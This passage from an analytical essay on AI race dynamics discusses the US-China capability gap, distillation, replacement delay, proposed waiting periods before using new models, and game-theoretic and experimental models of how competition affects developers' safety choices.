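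The gap between American and Chinese models seems to have narrowed during 2026. According to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research group Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Z.ai's model GLM-5.2 had topped a global ranking for coding by AI agents. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in good news about Chinese technology, but its figure continues the trend Bloomberg Intelligence found.

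The percentage gap between two developers' test scores can shrink while the delay between them stays the same, because scores bunch together as models approach full marks. Suppose a leader scores 60%, 78%, 90% and 95% at six-month intervals, and a follower gets each score six months later. When the leader reaches 78%, the follower is 23% below it. A year later the follower is only 5% below, although it is still six months behind.

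Estimates in months are more useful here, but they differ. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a four-month estimate by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an "open-weight" model, so the estimate combines the gap between China and the United States with the gap between open and closed models. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, as American export controls limit their makers' access to chips and a crackdown makes it harder for them to copy American models. Both figures could be right, because the first is an estimate of the present gap and the second is a forecast.

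A month of lag also represents more progress than it used to. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI now does part of the research. At that speed, a rival four months behind has eight months of progress at the old rate to make up. If Anthropic stopped and the rival progressed at only one and a half times the old rate, the rival would need more than five months to catch up.

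### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. It published a chart showing that o1's scores on a mathematics competition rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning. OpenAI hid most of the reasoning from users and did not explain the training in detail.

The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1. On 20 January 2025 it released the full model, R1, with its weights and a paper on how to train it. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, slightly above the 79.2% that DeepSeek listed for the December version of o1. On that test at least, DeepSeek had caught up a little over four months after OpenAI's preview.

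The central method was fairly simple. DeepSeek gave its existing base model mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer could check. The model attempted each problem several times, and training raised the probability of the attempts that scored above average for that problem. With only this training, an experimental version's score on the same examination rose from 15.6% to 71%.

The four months are a poor measure of how long DeepSeek would have taken without OpenAI. By releasing o1, OpenAI showed that the approach worked, roughly what it involved and how much it could improve a model. Suppose four approaches look equally promising, each takes four months to try, and only one works. A company that tries them one after another needs ten months on average, but a company that has seen which one worked for a rival needs only four. Even the ten-month figure assumes that the company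 would have thought the problem worth spending money on.

The evidence is mixed on whether R1 depended on o1. DeepSeek had described the reinforcement learning algorithm it used in a February 2024 paper, seven months before the o1 preview, so it was already working in this direction. But many laboratories had been experimenting with similar ideas, and companies invested heavily in them only after o1. People who emphasise this think that if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped, powerful AI might arrive five to ten years later. Chinese progress in 2026 makes such a long delay harder to believe, unless that progress depended on learning from American models.

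Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek's R1 and two months after Google's first. If Anthropic had vanished in the summer of 2024, reasoning models would probably have appeared when they did. Losing OpenAI might have made a large difference, because OpenAI showed the other companies what to do.

A follower's lag behind the leader is usually the least time it would have needed to build the same system without the leader's demonstration, since seeing a demonstration seldom slows anyone down. The replacement delay, which is how much later someone else would have built the system without the leader, can be shorter than this lag. Another company may have been closer than the follower, and without the leader the follower might have had more of the industry's researchers and chips.

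### Learning from a stronger model

Followers can take more from a leader than the knowledge that something works. In distillation, they send a stronger model many questions and train their own model on the answers. The stronger model's developer has already done the trial and error needed to produce good answers, so the follower can skip most of it.

DeepSeek measured the advantage of training a model on a stronger model's output, a method called distillation. It took a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series and trained one copy with reinforcement learning, as it had trained R1, and another on about 800,000 examples produced with R1's help. On the same mathematics exam, the copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 47% and the distilled copy scored 72.6%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that going beyond the best existing models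 might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled from its models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. So a follower can learn from a leader's outputs without intending to.

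A developer that depends on distilling a leader's models can follow the leader closely for years and still be unable to replace it. Its lag would be short partly because of the leader's work, and would grow if the leader stopped. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this point in *How to pace the US frontier* to argue that the United States could slow its own companies without simply letting China win, because Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to distill from, and worse algorithms and models to steal.

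The argument that stopping would slow followers is much stronger for a whole country than for a single company. If only Anthropic stopped, followers could distill from OpenAI's or Google's models instead and might lose very little. If every leading American company stopped, followers would lose all their best sources at once. A defender of Anthropic can therefore say that Anthropic's replacement delay is short without contradicting a campaigner for a national slowdown who says that stopping all the American companies would cause a long delay.

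Theft could shorten the lag further. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company soon trains AI able to replace its best researchers, China could probably steal the method, and perhaps the model too. If a careful developer builds such a system first, the rival it most fears could then get one sooner, even if that rival's own research is slow.

### Did worried founders start the race early?

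If a company had never been founded, the delay before someone else built the same technology could be much longer than if the company stopped today, because a young field depends more on a few people. Some critics blame the movement that worries about AI catastrophe for starting the race it now wants to slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began warning about superintelligence when hardly anyone took it seriously. DeepMind's founders met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in advanced AI, helping DeepMind find funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic.

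If only a few people believed in the approach that worked, their absence could have delayed it by years. Supporters of this view point to Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018. They say that a small team pursuing an unfashionable idea often makes the breakthrough, and they doubt that someone else would have done the same thing a month later. Others think the idea was close to obvious by then, because Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design GPT relies on, in 2017.

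David Manheim, who works on AI risk, imagined a history in which nobody raised the alarm about AI and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never existed. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories still develop language models, but more slowly, and sell them as dull office software. The public first encounters them in 2025. Because nobody talks about general intelligence, nobody invests heavily in making the models larger until companies notice how profitable this is.

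In Manheim's story, chips are better and more plentiful by then, so the companies can scale up quickly. Early in 2027 they build models about as capable as the real industry's would be at that point, and start using them internally without much thought for safety. The replacement delay is several years for the first useful language models but close to zero for the most dangerous ones. A late start gives the world no extra time to prepare, because progress is faster at the end and people spend the early years unaware of the problem.

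Manheim says the story isn't evidence, and its ending depends on there being enough chips. In reality, demand from AI companies paid for much of the recent growth in chip production, so a world without an AI race might have built fewer factories. Manheim avoids this problem by imagining that ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines, has to license its technology to other firms. Without that licensing, companies that discovered scaling late might also have had to wait for chips, and some of the early delay would have lasted. But the story counts against assuming that a two-year delay to ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by two years.

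Other defenders of the movement argue that critics who blame it for inspiring the laboratories should also credit it for the people now working on AI risk. Without the movement, they say, AI would have developed more slowly, but people would have faced the same dangers with less understanding of them. This is partly a claim about g, the proportional fall in risk from each month of preparation. If hardly anyone is preparing, a month might reduce the risk by 0.2% instead of 2%. A five-year delay would then cut a 20% risk to 17.7%, about the same as six months of preparation at the 2% rate.

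This reply is strong only if the movement could not have done this preparation without the companies. Academics and charities could have studied AI risk without founding any frontier laboratories, though they would have had weaker models to study. Some of the work is also hard to count as purely a benefit or purely a harm. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them worried about safety, showed how to train AI using human judgments of its behaviour. That method later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to start a commercial boom.

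AI now attracts so much money that adding or removing one group of worried people probably changes when advanced AI arrives much less than it may have in the early years. A small test came in 2022, when Anthropic held back the first Claude. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of that November, so Anthropic's restraint delayed public access to a capable chatbot by several months at most.

### What a short wait buys

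Anthropic announced two further delays in November 2026. It put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by six weeks for its next model. It also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable until 14 days after training it. Amodei wants a law that would impose a similar wait, initially 60 to 90 days, on every frontier company.

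Using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research, Lifland estimated that six weeks without pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Waiting periods would cause longer delays, and he estimated how far they would push back two milestones. At the earlier one, a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers with no AI. At the later one, AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything and can do nearly all white-collar work.

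*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's latest takeoff model but measures the delay to superintelligence, an even later milestone.

| Wait before using new models for research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
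| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The estimates look different mainly because they measure the delay to different points. Each generation of AI helps build the next, so a wait adds some delay in every generation. More generations pass before superintelligence than before AI can fully automate research, so the delay to superintelligence is longer.

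The cost per generation is smaller than the wait itself, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. A simple equation captures the effect. Let S be how much the newest model would speed up research. Without a wait, S grows in proportion to itself, so dS/dt = rS. With a wait of τ days, researchers are using an older model, and

dS/dt = rS(t − τ).

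With a wait of τ, S still grows exponentially, but its growth rate falls from r to λ, where λ = re^(−λτ). If S would otherwise double every 91 days, a 14-day wait makes it double about every 100 days. Four doublings then take about 37 days longer, which matches Gould and Bostock's figure. A 60-day wait adds about 142 days over four doublings, close to their 126. A nine-month wait, which Lifland and colleagues suggested in August, adds about 16 months.

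Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a cruder estimate that leaves this effect out. He assumed that six generations of Claude would pass before Anthropic lost the ability to stop its AI, and that there would be no progress during the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then add up to a delay of 84 days. He called these assumptions optimistic and still found the offer hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half of his, and they conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

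A pretraining delay achieves even less because it happens only once and doesn't slow the rest of the research. Staff can keep improving their algorithms during the delay, and the postponed run benefits from those improvements. Because of this concern, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes restricting the use of new models instead of their training. A company would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version. It could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed period had passed, initially ten days and possibly rising to 90.

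All these figures depend on how much AI speeds up research. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) alters the AI Futures model so that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a good test result will lead to something valuable in the real world, a skill that is harder to measure and so harder to train. That change alone moves the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. This 20-month difference is nearly five times the delay Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait. If the newest AI helps researchers less than the AI Futures Project thinks, keeping it from them for two weeks also slows their work less.

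The estimates also describe a leading company's progress, and Lifland's longer delays assume that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. The estimates apply to the whole industry only if other companies near the front also wait, as they would under Amodei's proposed law. Anthropic has promised its 14-day wait on its own. If it were three months ahead, it could lose 37 days and still finish first, and powerful AI would arrive 37 days later. If it were one month ahead, powerful AI would arrive only one month later, because a rival that had not waited would get there first. If it were level with its rival or behind, the wait would delay only Anthropic.

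## Whether another competitor makes rivals less careful

A developer that barely affects how soon powerful AI arrives can still do harm if competing with it makes other developers less careful. In the formula above, k is the proportional rise in rivals' risk from the added competition. In the first invented case, a developer with half its rivals' risk and a 40% chance of coming first lowers the overall risk from 20% to 16%. If k is one third, its rivals' risk rises to about 26.7% and the overall risk returns to 20%, even though the technology arrives no sooner.

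We can't observe what OpenAI and Google would have done since 2021 if Anthropic hadn't existed, so most research on race pressure consists of mathematical modeling. The models can show when an extra competitor should make others less careful, but they can't provide a realistic value for k.

### A race between two teams

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to µ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, which ends the race. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

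The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution closes only a tenth of the gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest. If µ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest by dropping precautions.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

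Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Take two teams with µ at 1.5 and e at 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team then cut its safety to 0.87, its chance of winning would rise by about 0.03/1.5, or two percentage points. Winning is worth about 0.9 more to it than losing, so this would raise its expected payoff by about 0.018. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI would be three percentage points more likely to cause a disaster, which would lower its expected payoff by 0.015, leaving a net gain of about 0.003.

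Its rival reasons in the same way, and both keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.75. At that level, a team's gain from a further small cut would exactly equal its loss, so neither has reason to move. The chance of disaster is 25%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety.

The same calculation works for any number of teams, n. A small cut of ε in safety gains a team εse/µ and costs it ε/n, and the two are equal when

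s = µ/(en).

If that comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

In this formula, more teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A team in a crowded race will probably lose, so its own recklessness harms it less often, while a small cut in safety still improves its chance of winning by as much as it would with fewer teams.

Information also affects risk. The table uses the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived for three situations, with µ set to 1.5 throughout. The percentages show how risk changes with each factor and are not forecasts.

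| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 63% | 63% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 44% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

A team that knows its own capability takes more risks if it is weak, because it is unlikely to win any other way. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability.

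When everyone knows everyone's capability, the gap between the top two teams determines how safe the leader can be for a given enmity. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of s. The runner-up can win only by choosing a level below s − 0.2. If its enmity is 1, losing is worth nothing to it, so it will accept any risk to win, and the leader can stay ahead only with a safety level of 0.2 or less. If its enmity is 0.5, the runner-up gets 0.5s if the leader wins and less than s − 0.2 if it overtakes, so it has no reason to overtake when s is 0.4 or less. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

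More teams generally mean more risk, but extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The model also suggests that an entrant does the most harm in a small field. With an enmity of 1 and no information, a third team doubles the risk from 25% to 50% (k = 1), while a sixth raises it only from 70% to 75% (k ≈ 0.07). If the model is right, Anthropic would have added more race pressure by entering in 2021 than it would remove by leaving a field of nine or ten companies today. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. Founding a new laboratory does the opposite, but its founders would object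 that the model gives every team the same motives and so leaves out their reason for founding it.

### A team that cares more about safety

A careful developer can be modeled as having low enmity, meaning that it would much rather see a rival succeed than risk a disaster. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the enmity of the team behind it, because that team decides whether to try to overtake. The leader's own enmity makes no difference, so a careful leader with a ruthless rival close behind has to be almost as reckless as a ruthless leader would be.

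In an invented race, two companies with an enmity of 1 have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.7. The gap is 0.3, so the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk is 70%. A third company then enters.

| Entrant's capability | Entrant's enmity | Who wins | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | – | Existing leader | 70% |
| 0.9 | 1 | Existing leader | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | Existing leader | 70% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | Existing leader | 80% |
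| 1.1 | 0.25 | Entrant | 90% |
| 1.4 | 0.25 | Entrant | 60% |

A careful entrant that is behind does less harm than a ruthless one, because it is less tempted to overtake the leader. At 0.9, the careful entrant does no harm. At 0.95, it is close enough to take the lead if the leader stays as careful as before, so the leader cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

The entrant does the most harm when it takes a narrow lead. At 1.1 it is only 0.1 ahead of a company that will accept any risk to win, so it has to lower its own safety to 0.1 to stay in front. By its own values it would have done better to stay out. Winning gives it a 10% chance of success, worth 0.1, whereas the existing leader would have had a 30% chance, worth 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225 to the entrant. Once in the race, the entrant can't easily back down, because whenever the other company relaxes, the entrant can win safely enough to make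 winning worthwhile.

The entrant lowers the risk only if its lead is larger than the lead it replaced, as it is at 1.4. But a company with the same capability and an enmity of 1 would have lowered the risk just as much.

Better safety methods help more than better motives here. Suppose making AI safe slows the entrant down half as much as it slows its rivals. With a capability of 1.1, the entrant can now reach a safety level of 0.2 without falling behind, so the risk is 80%, which is still higher than before it arrived. It needs a lead of more than 0.15 to reduce the risk, while a company without its methods would need more than 0.3. Anthropic argued in 2023 for training its own models on the grounds that safety research needs access to them. That argument fits this version of premise 2 better than a claim about the company's character does.

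These results are bleak partly because the team with the highest score always wins. A leader that slows down slightly too much is certain to lose, so it has no room to act on its values.

### When rivals are close, or seem to be

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, revised the model by adding luck. There are two competitors, which they think of as states. Each has a performance k, equal to its capability minus its safety (a different k from the one in the formula above). The first competitor wins with probability

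e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 0, both have an even chance whatever they do. A competitor whose performance is better by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time if m is 6 and more than 99% of the time if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model.

When luck matters a great deal, cutting corners gives little advantage, and both sides stay safe. Risk nearly always rises as luck matters less. Luck came to matter less during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans knew enough to forecast roughly when they would finish, and they spent heavily on the project. AI developers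 that think more computing power will reliably produce better models are in a position similar to that of the Americans in 1942.

In the revised model, knowing a rival's capability has two opposite effects. Competitors that learn they are far apart compete less hard, because the one behind has little hope of catching up, while those that learn they are close cut their precautions sharply. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the first effect is stronger until decisiveness reaches about 6, so openness is safer than secrecy below that level and more dangerous above it. As in the original model, the race is safest when competitors don't know even their own capability, but no company can choose to be that ignorant.

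Sputnik's launch in October 1957 showed the Americans that the Soviets were slightly ahead in space. The Americans tried and failed to launch their own satellite that December, then put one into orbit four months after Sputnik. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret during the 1970s and 1980s without provoking a race, because its rivals didn't know how far along it was.

A false belief about a rival's progress can have the same effect as a true one. In the 2013 model with an enmity of 1, a leader that knows it is 0.5 ahead will choose a safety level of 0.5. If it thinks its lead is only 0.1, it will choose 0.1, and the risk will be 90% instead of 50%. The missile gap was an error of this kind. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that Khrushchev boasted about his missiles because he expected a discouraged America to give up. But the Americans had no reliable way to check his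 claims, and they built faster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also quote Albert Einstein, who said after the war that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

A developer that follows Musk's advice to overestimate its competitors will therefore cut more corners than the race requires. A new entrant that never gets close to the lead can also do harm if the leader thinks it is close. Such mistakes are easy to make when companies keep their best models to themselves. A careful developer could reduce them by letting outsiders verify how capable its internal models are. But this would make things worse if the developer turned out to be nearly level with its rivals in a decisive race.

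In the original model, the loser stops work and does no further harm. The second revision by Emery-Xu and colleagues lets both competitors contribute to the danger, as AI companies would if they all went on building. Each competitor's precautions still slow it down just as much, but they now prevent only part of the risk. The safety level that each chooses falls by 45% if the two contribute equally, enmity is 0.9, and neither knows its own capability or the other's.

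In a summary of the paper for an online forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argued that leading AI laboratories had contradicted the 2013 prediction, because they regularly published their results and still invested heavily in safety. They suggested that progress was too uncertain for cutting corners to be worthwhile. Since then the companies have become more secretive, and the four largest American developers have weakened their promises to pause, as the model would predict if the race has become more decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also advise readers of the summary not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

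### More companies or more money

The 2013 model takes each team's capability as given. In practice, companies must divide limited chips and researchers between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model that choice for companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In their model, if more companies share the same total resources, each devotes a larger share to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

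The result applies most directly to a company that splits an existing pool of resources, as Anthropic partly did when its founders left OpenAI. A new company may also attract money that would otherwise have gone outside the industry. In the model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are only a few companies, they spend enough of the extra money on safety to reduce the risk from AGI, but above a critical number of companies, extra money increases it.

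The critical number is also the point at which companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. They do so "because other firms are racing," Wioletta Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the race, because everyone would suffer it equally.

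This is premise 1 without the altruism. Each company is right that the others would continue without it, though its own participation is part of the reason they continue. A purely selfish company would therefore behave much like one that sincerely accepts the careful developer's argument, and it might also ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies may support common rules not only out of public spirit but also because the rules relieve them of pressure to sacrifice safety. Amodei's call for legislation is consistent with sincerity, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals.

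However, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that entry by a cautious public project can make the race safer in some circumstances. Its rivals have less reason to hurry if they know that it will move slowly. A company that committed itself to moving slowly might have the same effect, but it would have to convince its rivals that it would keep its word even when it was about to lose. A government can set up a laboratory with no investors to satisfy, whereas Anthropic has shareholders and has already dropped the promise that most resembled such a commitment.

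Economists disagree about whether extra competitors are always harmful. Mattias Polborn, one of the three authors, had reached the opposite result a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025). In his model, every player ends up with a working product unless there is a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe depends only on the least restrained player. A player that is stricter than the least restrained one gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match. All players end up at the same level of restriction, which is set by the player that most wants to win.

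In this model, a race between two players is the worst case, provided that players care much more about avoiding catastrophe than about winning. Suppose each player's chance of winning is proportional to how unrestrained its technology is. If two players are equally unrestrained and one loosens its restrictions by 1%, its chance of winning rises by about 0.25 percentage points. With three players the rise is about 0.22 points, and with five it is 0.16. Each player therefore gains less from cutting corners as the number of players grows, while a catastrophe would be nearly as bad.

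A careful third company would therefore lower the risk in Polborn's model, as long as it didn't want to win more than the most reckless player does. This supports premise 4 but counts against premises 2 and 3, because the company would have to abandon its own standards and would help only by making any one player's corner-cutting less decisive. This model differs from the later one mainly in how the prize works. An extra company may make the race safer if several can profit from powerful AI at the same time, but it makes the race more dangerous if nearly everything goes to the first to build it. The first-to-build version of the careful developer's argument assumes that being first matters a great deal, so its defenders can't easily appeal to Polborn's more reassuring result.

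Competition can even make companies too slow to release a product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each decide whether to release a possibly unsafe AI now or test it first. Both may release too early if the advantage of going first is large, but if their systems are similar and private testing is unreliable, each may prefer to wait and learn from the other's mistakes. The second result depends on a company being able to withdraw an unsafe product after one period and prevent further harm. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for an AI that has escaped human control.

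How hard companies race depends on how much they mind losing, as well as on how many of them there are. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the 2013 model to study a pledge by every developer to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Everyone values the donations to some extent, so the pledge makes losing less bad and works like a cut in enmity. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, pledge half the prize, and regard a successful AI whose profits go to good causes as 60% as valuable as winning outright. Their effective enmity falls to 0.625. With µ at 1.5 and capabilities public, the risk falls from 52% to 36%. The pledge takes effect only if every developer signs, so a careful entrant that signed alone would not reduce the pressure to race.

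*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) notes that competitors in both the 2013 model and the 2026 one choose only once. Neither model therefore allows for a leader that pauses near the end. But in Gan's model, where labs can choose to slow down at any point, adding more labs also makes each lab race harder.

### A race with paid participants

All these models assume that competitors calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and included 338 of them, from 172 pairs, in their main analysis. Each person received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices and luck.

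Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other participant. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually earned slightly more money. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone further won £2, and tied players split it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

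The rules made some risk-taking attractive even in the 90% group. Against an opponent who always played Safe, a participant who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds would win the whole prize instead of half, with only a 10% chance of a setback.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Participants | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

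Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was negligible, at about 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe more often than the others by about a third of a standard deviation. That effect is small to moderate and was barely statistically significant. The researchers had also predicted that people's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would influence how often they chose Unsafe, but found no significant link.

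When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people tended to copy their opponents. Among people who had just played Safe themselves, someone with an even chance of choosing Unsafe after the opponent played Safe would have about a 65% chance after the opponent played Unsafe. In a different analysis, which gave each pair its own starting tendency, the estimate fell by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the apparent copying may therefore come from some pairs being more reckless than others from the start.

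Participants who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but the evidence is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, a player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe had about a 57% chance when one step behind. The result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out people's first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among people who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Position is also hard to separate from past behaviour, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as causal.

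The experiment supports one assumption behind the idea of race pressure, that ordinary people may take risks because a competitor has, whatever their general attitude to risk. It can't show that competition made them reckless, because no group played alone for comparison. Everyone faced only one opponent, so the results also can't be used to estimate the effect of an extra company.

The stakes also differed from those of an AI race, because a setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. People might be more careful when they could hurt others, or less careful if, like the companies in the 2026 model, they thought others would take the risk anyway. The players were individuals, 44% of them from South Africa, with a few pounds at stake and two minutes for each decision. A company has directors, regulators, a reputation, and employees who may resign, as Coxon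 did. It has also invested billions of dollars to avoid falling behind.

Anthropic's own conduct is in some ways better evidence. It weakened its safety policy in February 2026 because of what it expected its rivals to do. This shows that Anthropic responds to competitive pressure, but not how much pressure it puts on its rivals. To estimate that, researchers would need internal records from OpenAI or Google showing which tests they shortened and which launches they brought forward in response to Anthropic.

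## What a lead can be used for

A company that is far enough ahead can ignore race pressure for a while. The usual plan is for the careful developer to gain a lead, build the most dangerous AI it can still control, and then pause development to work on safety while its rivals catch up. It resumes just before they overtake it. This is called "spending" or "burning" the lead.

In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) says he would prefer a global pause, ideally lasting decades. If nobody can arrange one, his backup plan is for the companies that take the danger seriously to pause together for as long as they are jointly ahead of the nearest company that doesn't. They would then release a superintelligence they hope is safe, at the last possible moment. He wants them to stop late so that they can do safety research with AI that is almost superintelligent. He admits that the plan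 is dangerous but finds it "hard to think of a better one".

The leader may be able to pause for longer if other careful companies pause too. For example, if it is one month ahead of another careful company and three months ahead of a careless one, it can pause for one month on its own, or for three if the other careful company also pauses.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the forum user CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it is already following a version of the plan. CA23 expects Anthropic to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause until it has used up its lead, then finish development and "gamble on a pivotal act", a single action that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. The plan needs some such ending to deal with the rival that comes second. Amodei denies that Anthropic is rushing to be first, but Anthropic's promise in its scaling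 policy to delay if it is clearly well ahead is close to the pause CA23 describes.

### How a three-month lead shrinks

Suppose the careful developer reaches its stopping point on 1 January, and its rival has three months of work left to reach the same point. The rival then works 20% faster, because it can copy the leader's products and hire some of its staff.

| Date | What the careful developer does | Work the rival has left, at its old speed |
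|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Stops training and tests whether its model is as dangerous as it thinks | 3 months |
| 15 January | Confirms the danger and moves its researchers to safety | 2.4 months |
| 1 February | Continues the safety work | 1.8 months |
| 1 March | Moves its researchers back and prepares to restart | 0.6 months |
| 15 March | Resumes training, level with its rival | none |

The three-month lead has given the developer time for six weeks of safety work. If the developer's own risk was 10% and each month of work cuts it by 2%, the risk is now 9.7%. At Gan's higher figure of 8.3% a month, it is 8.8%. The work would have to cut the risk by 37% a month to halve it in six weeks. The developer has also used up its lead, so it faces the remaining danger after a rival has caught up.

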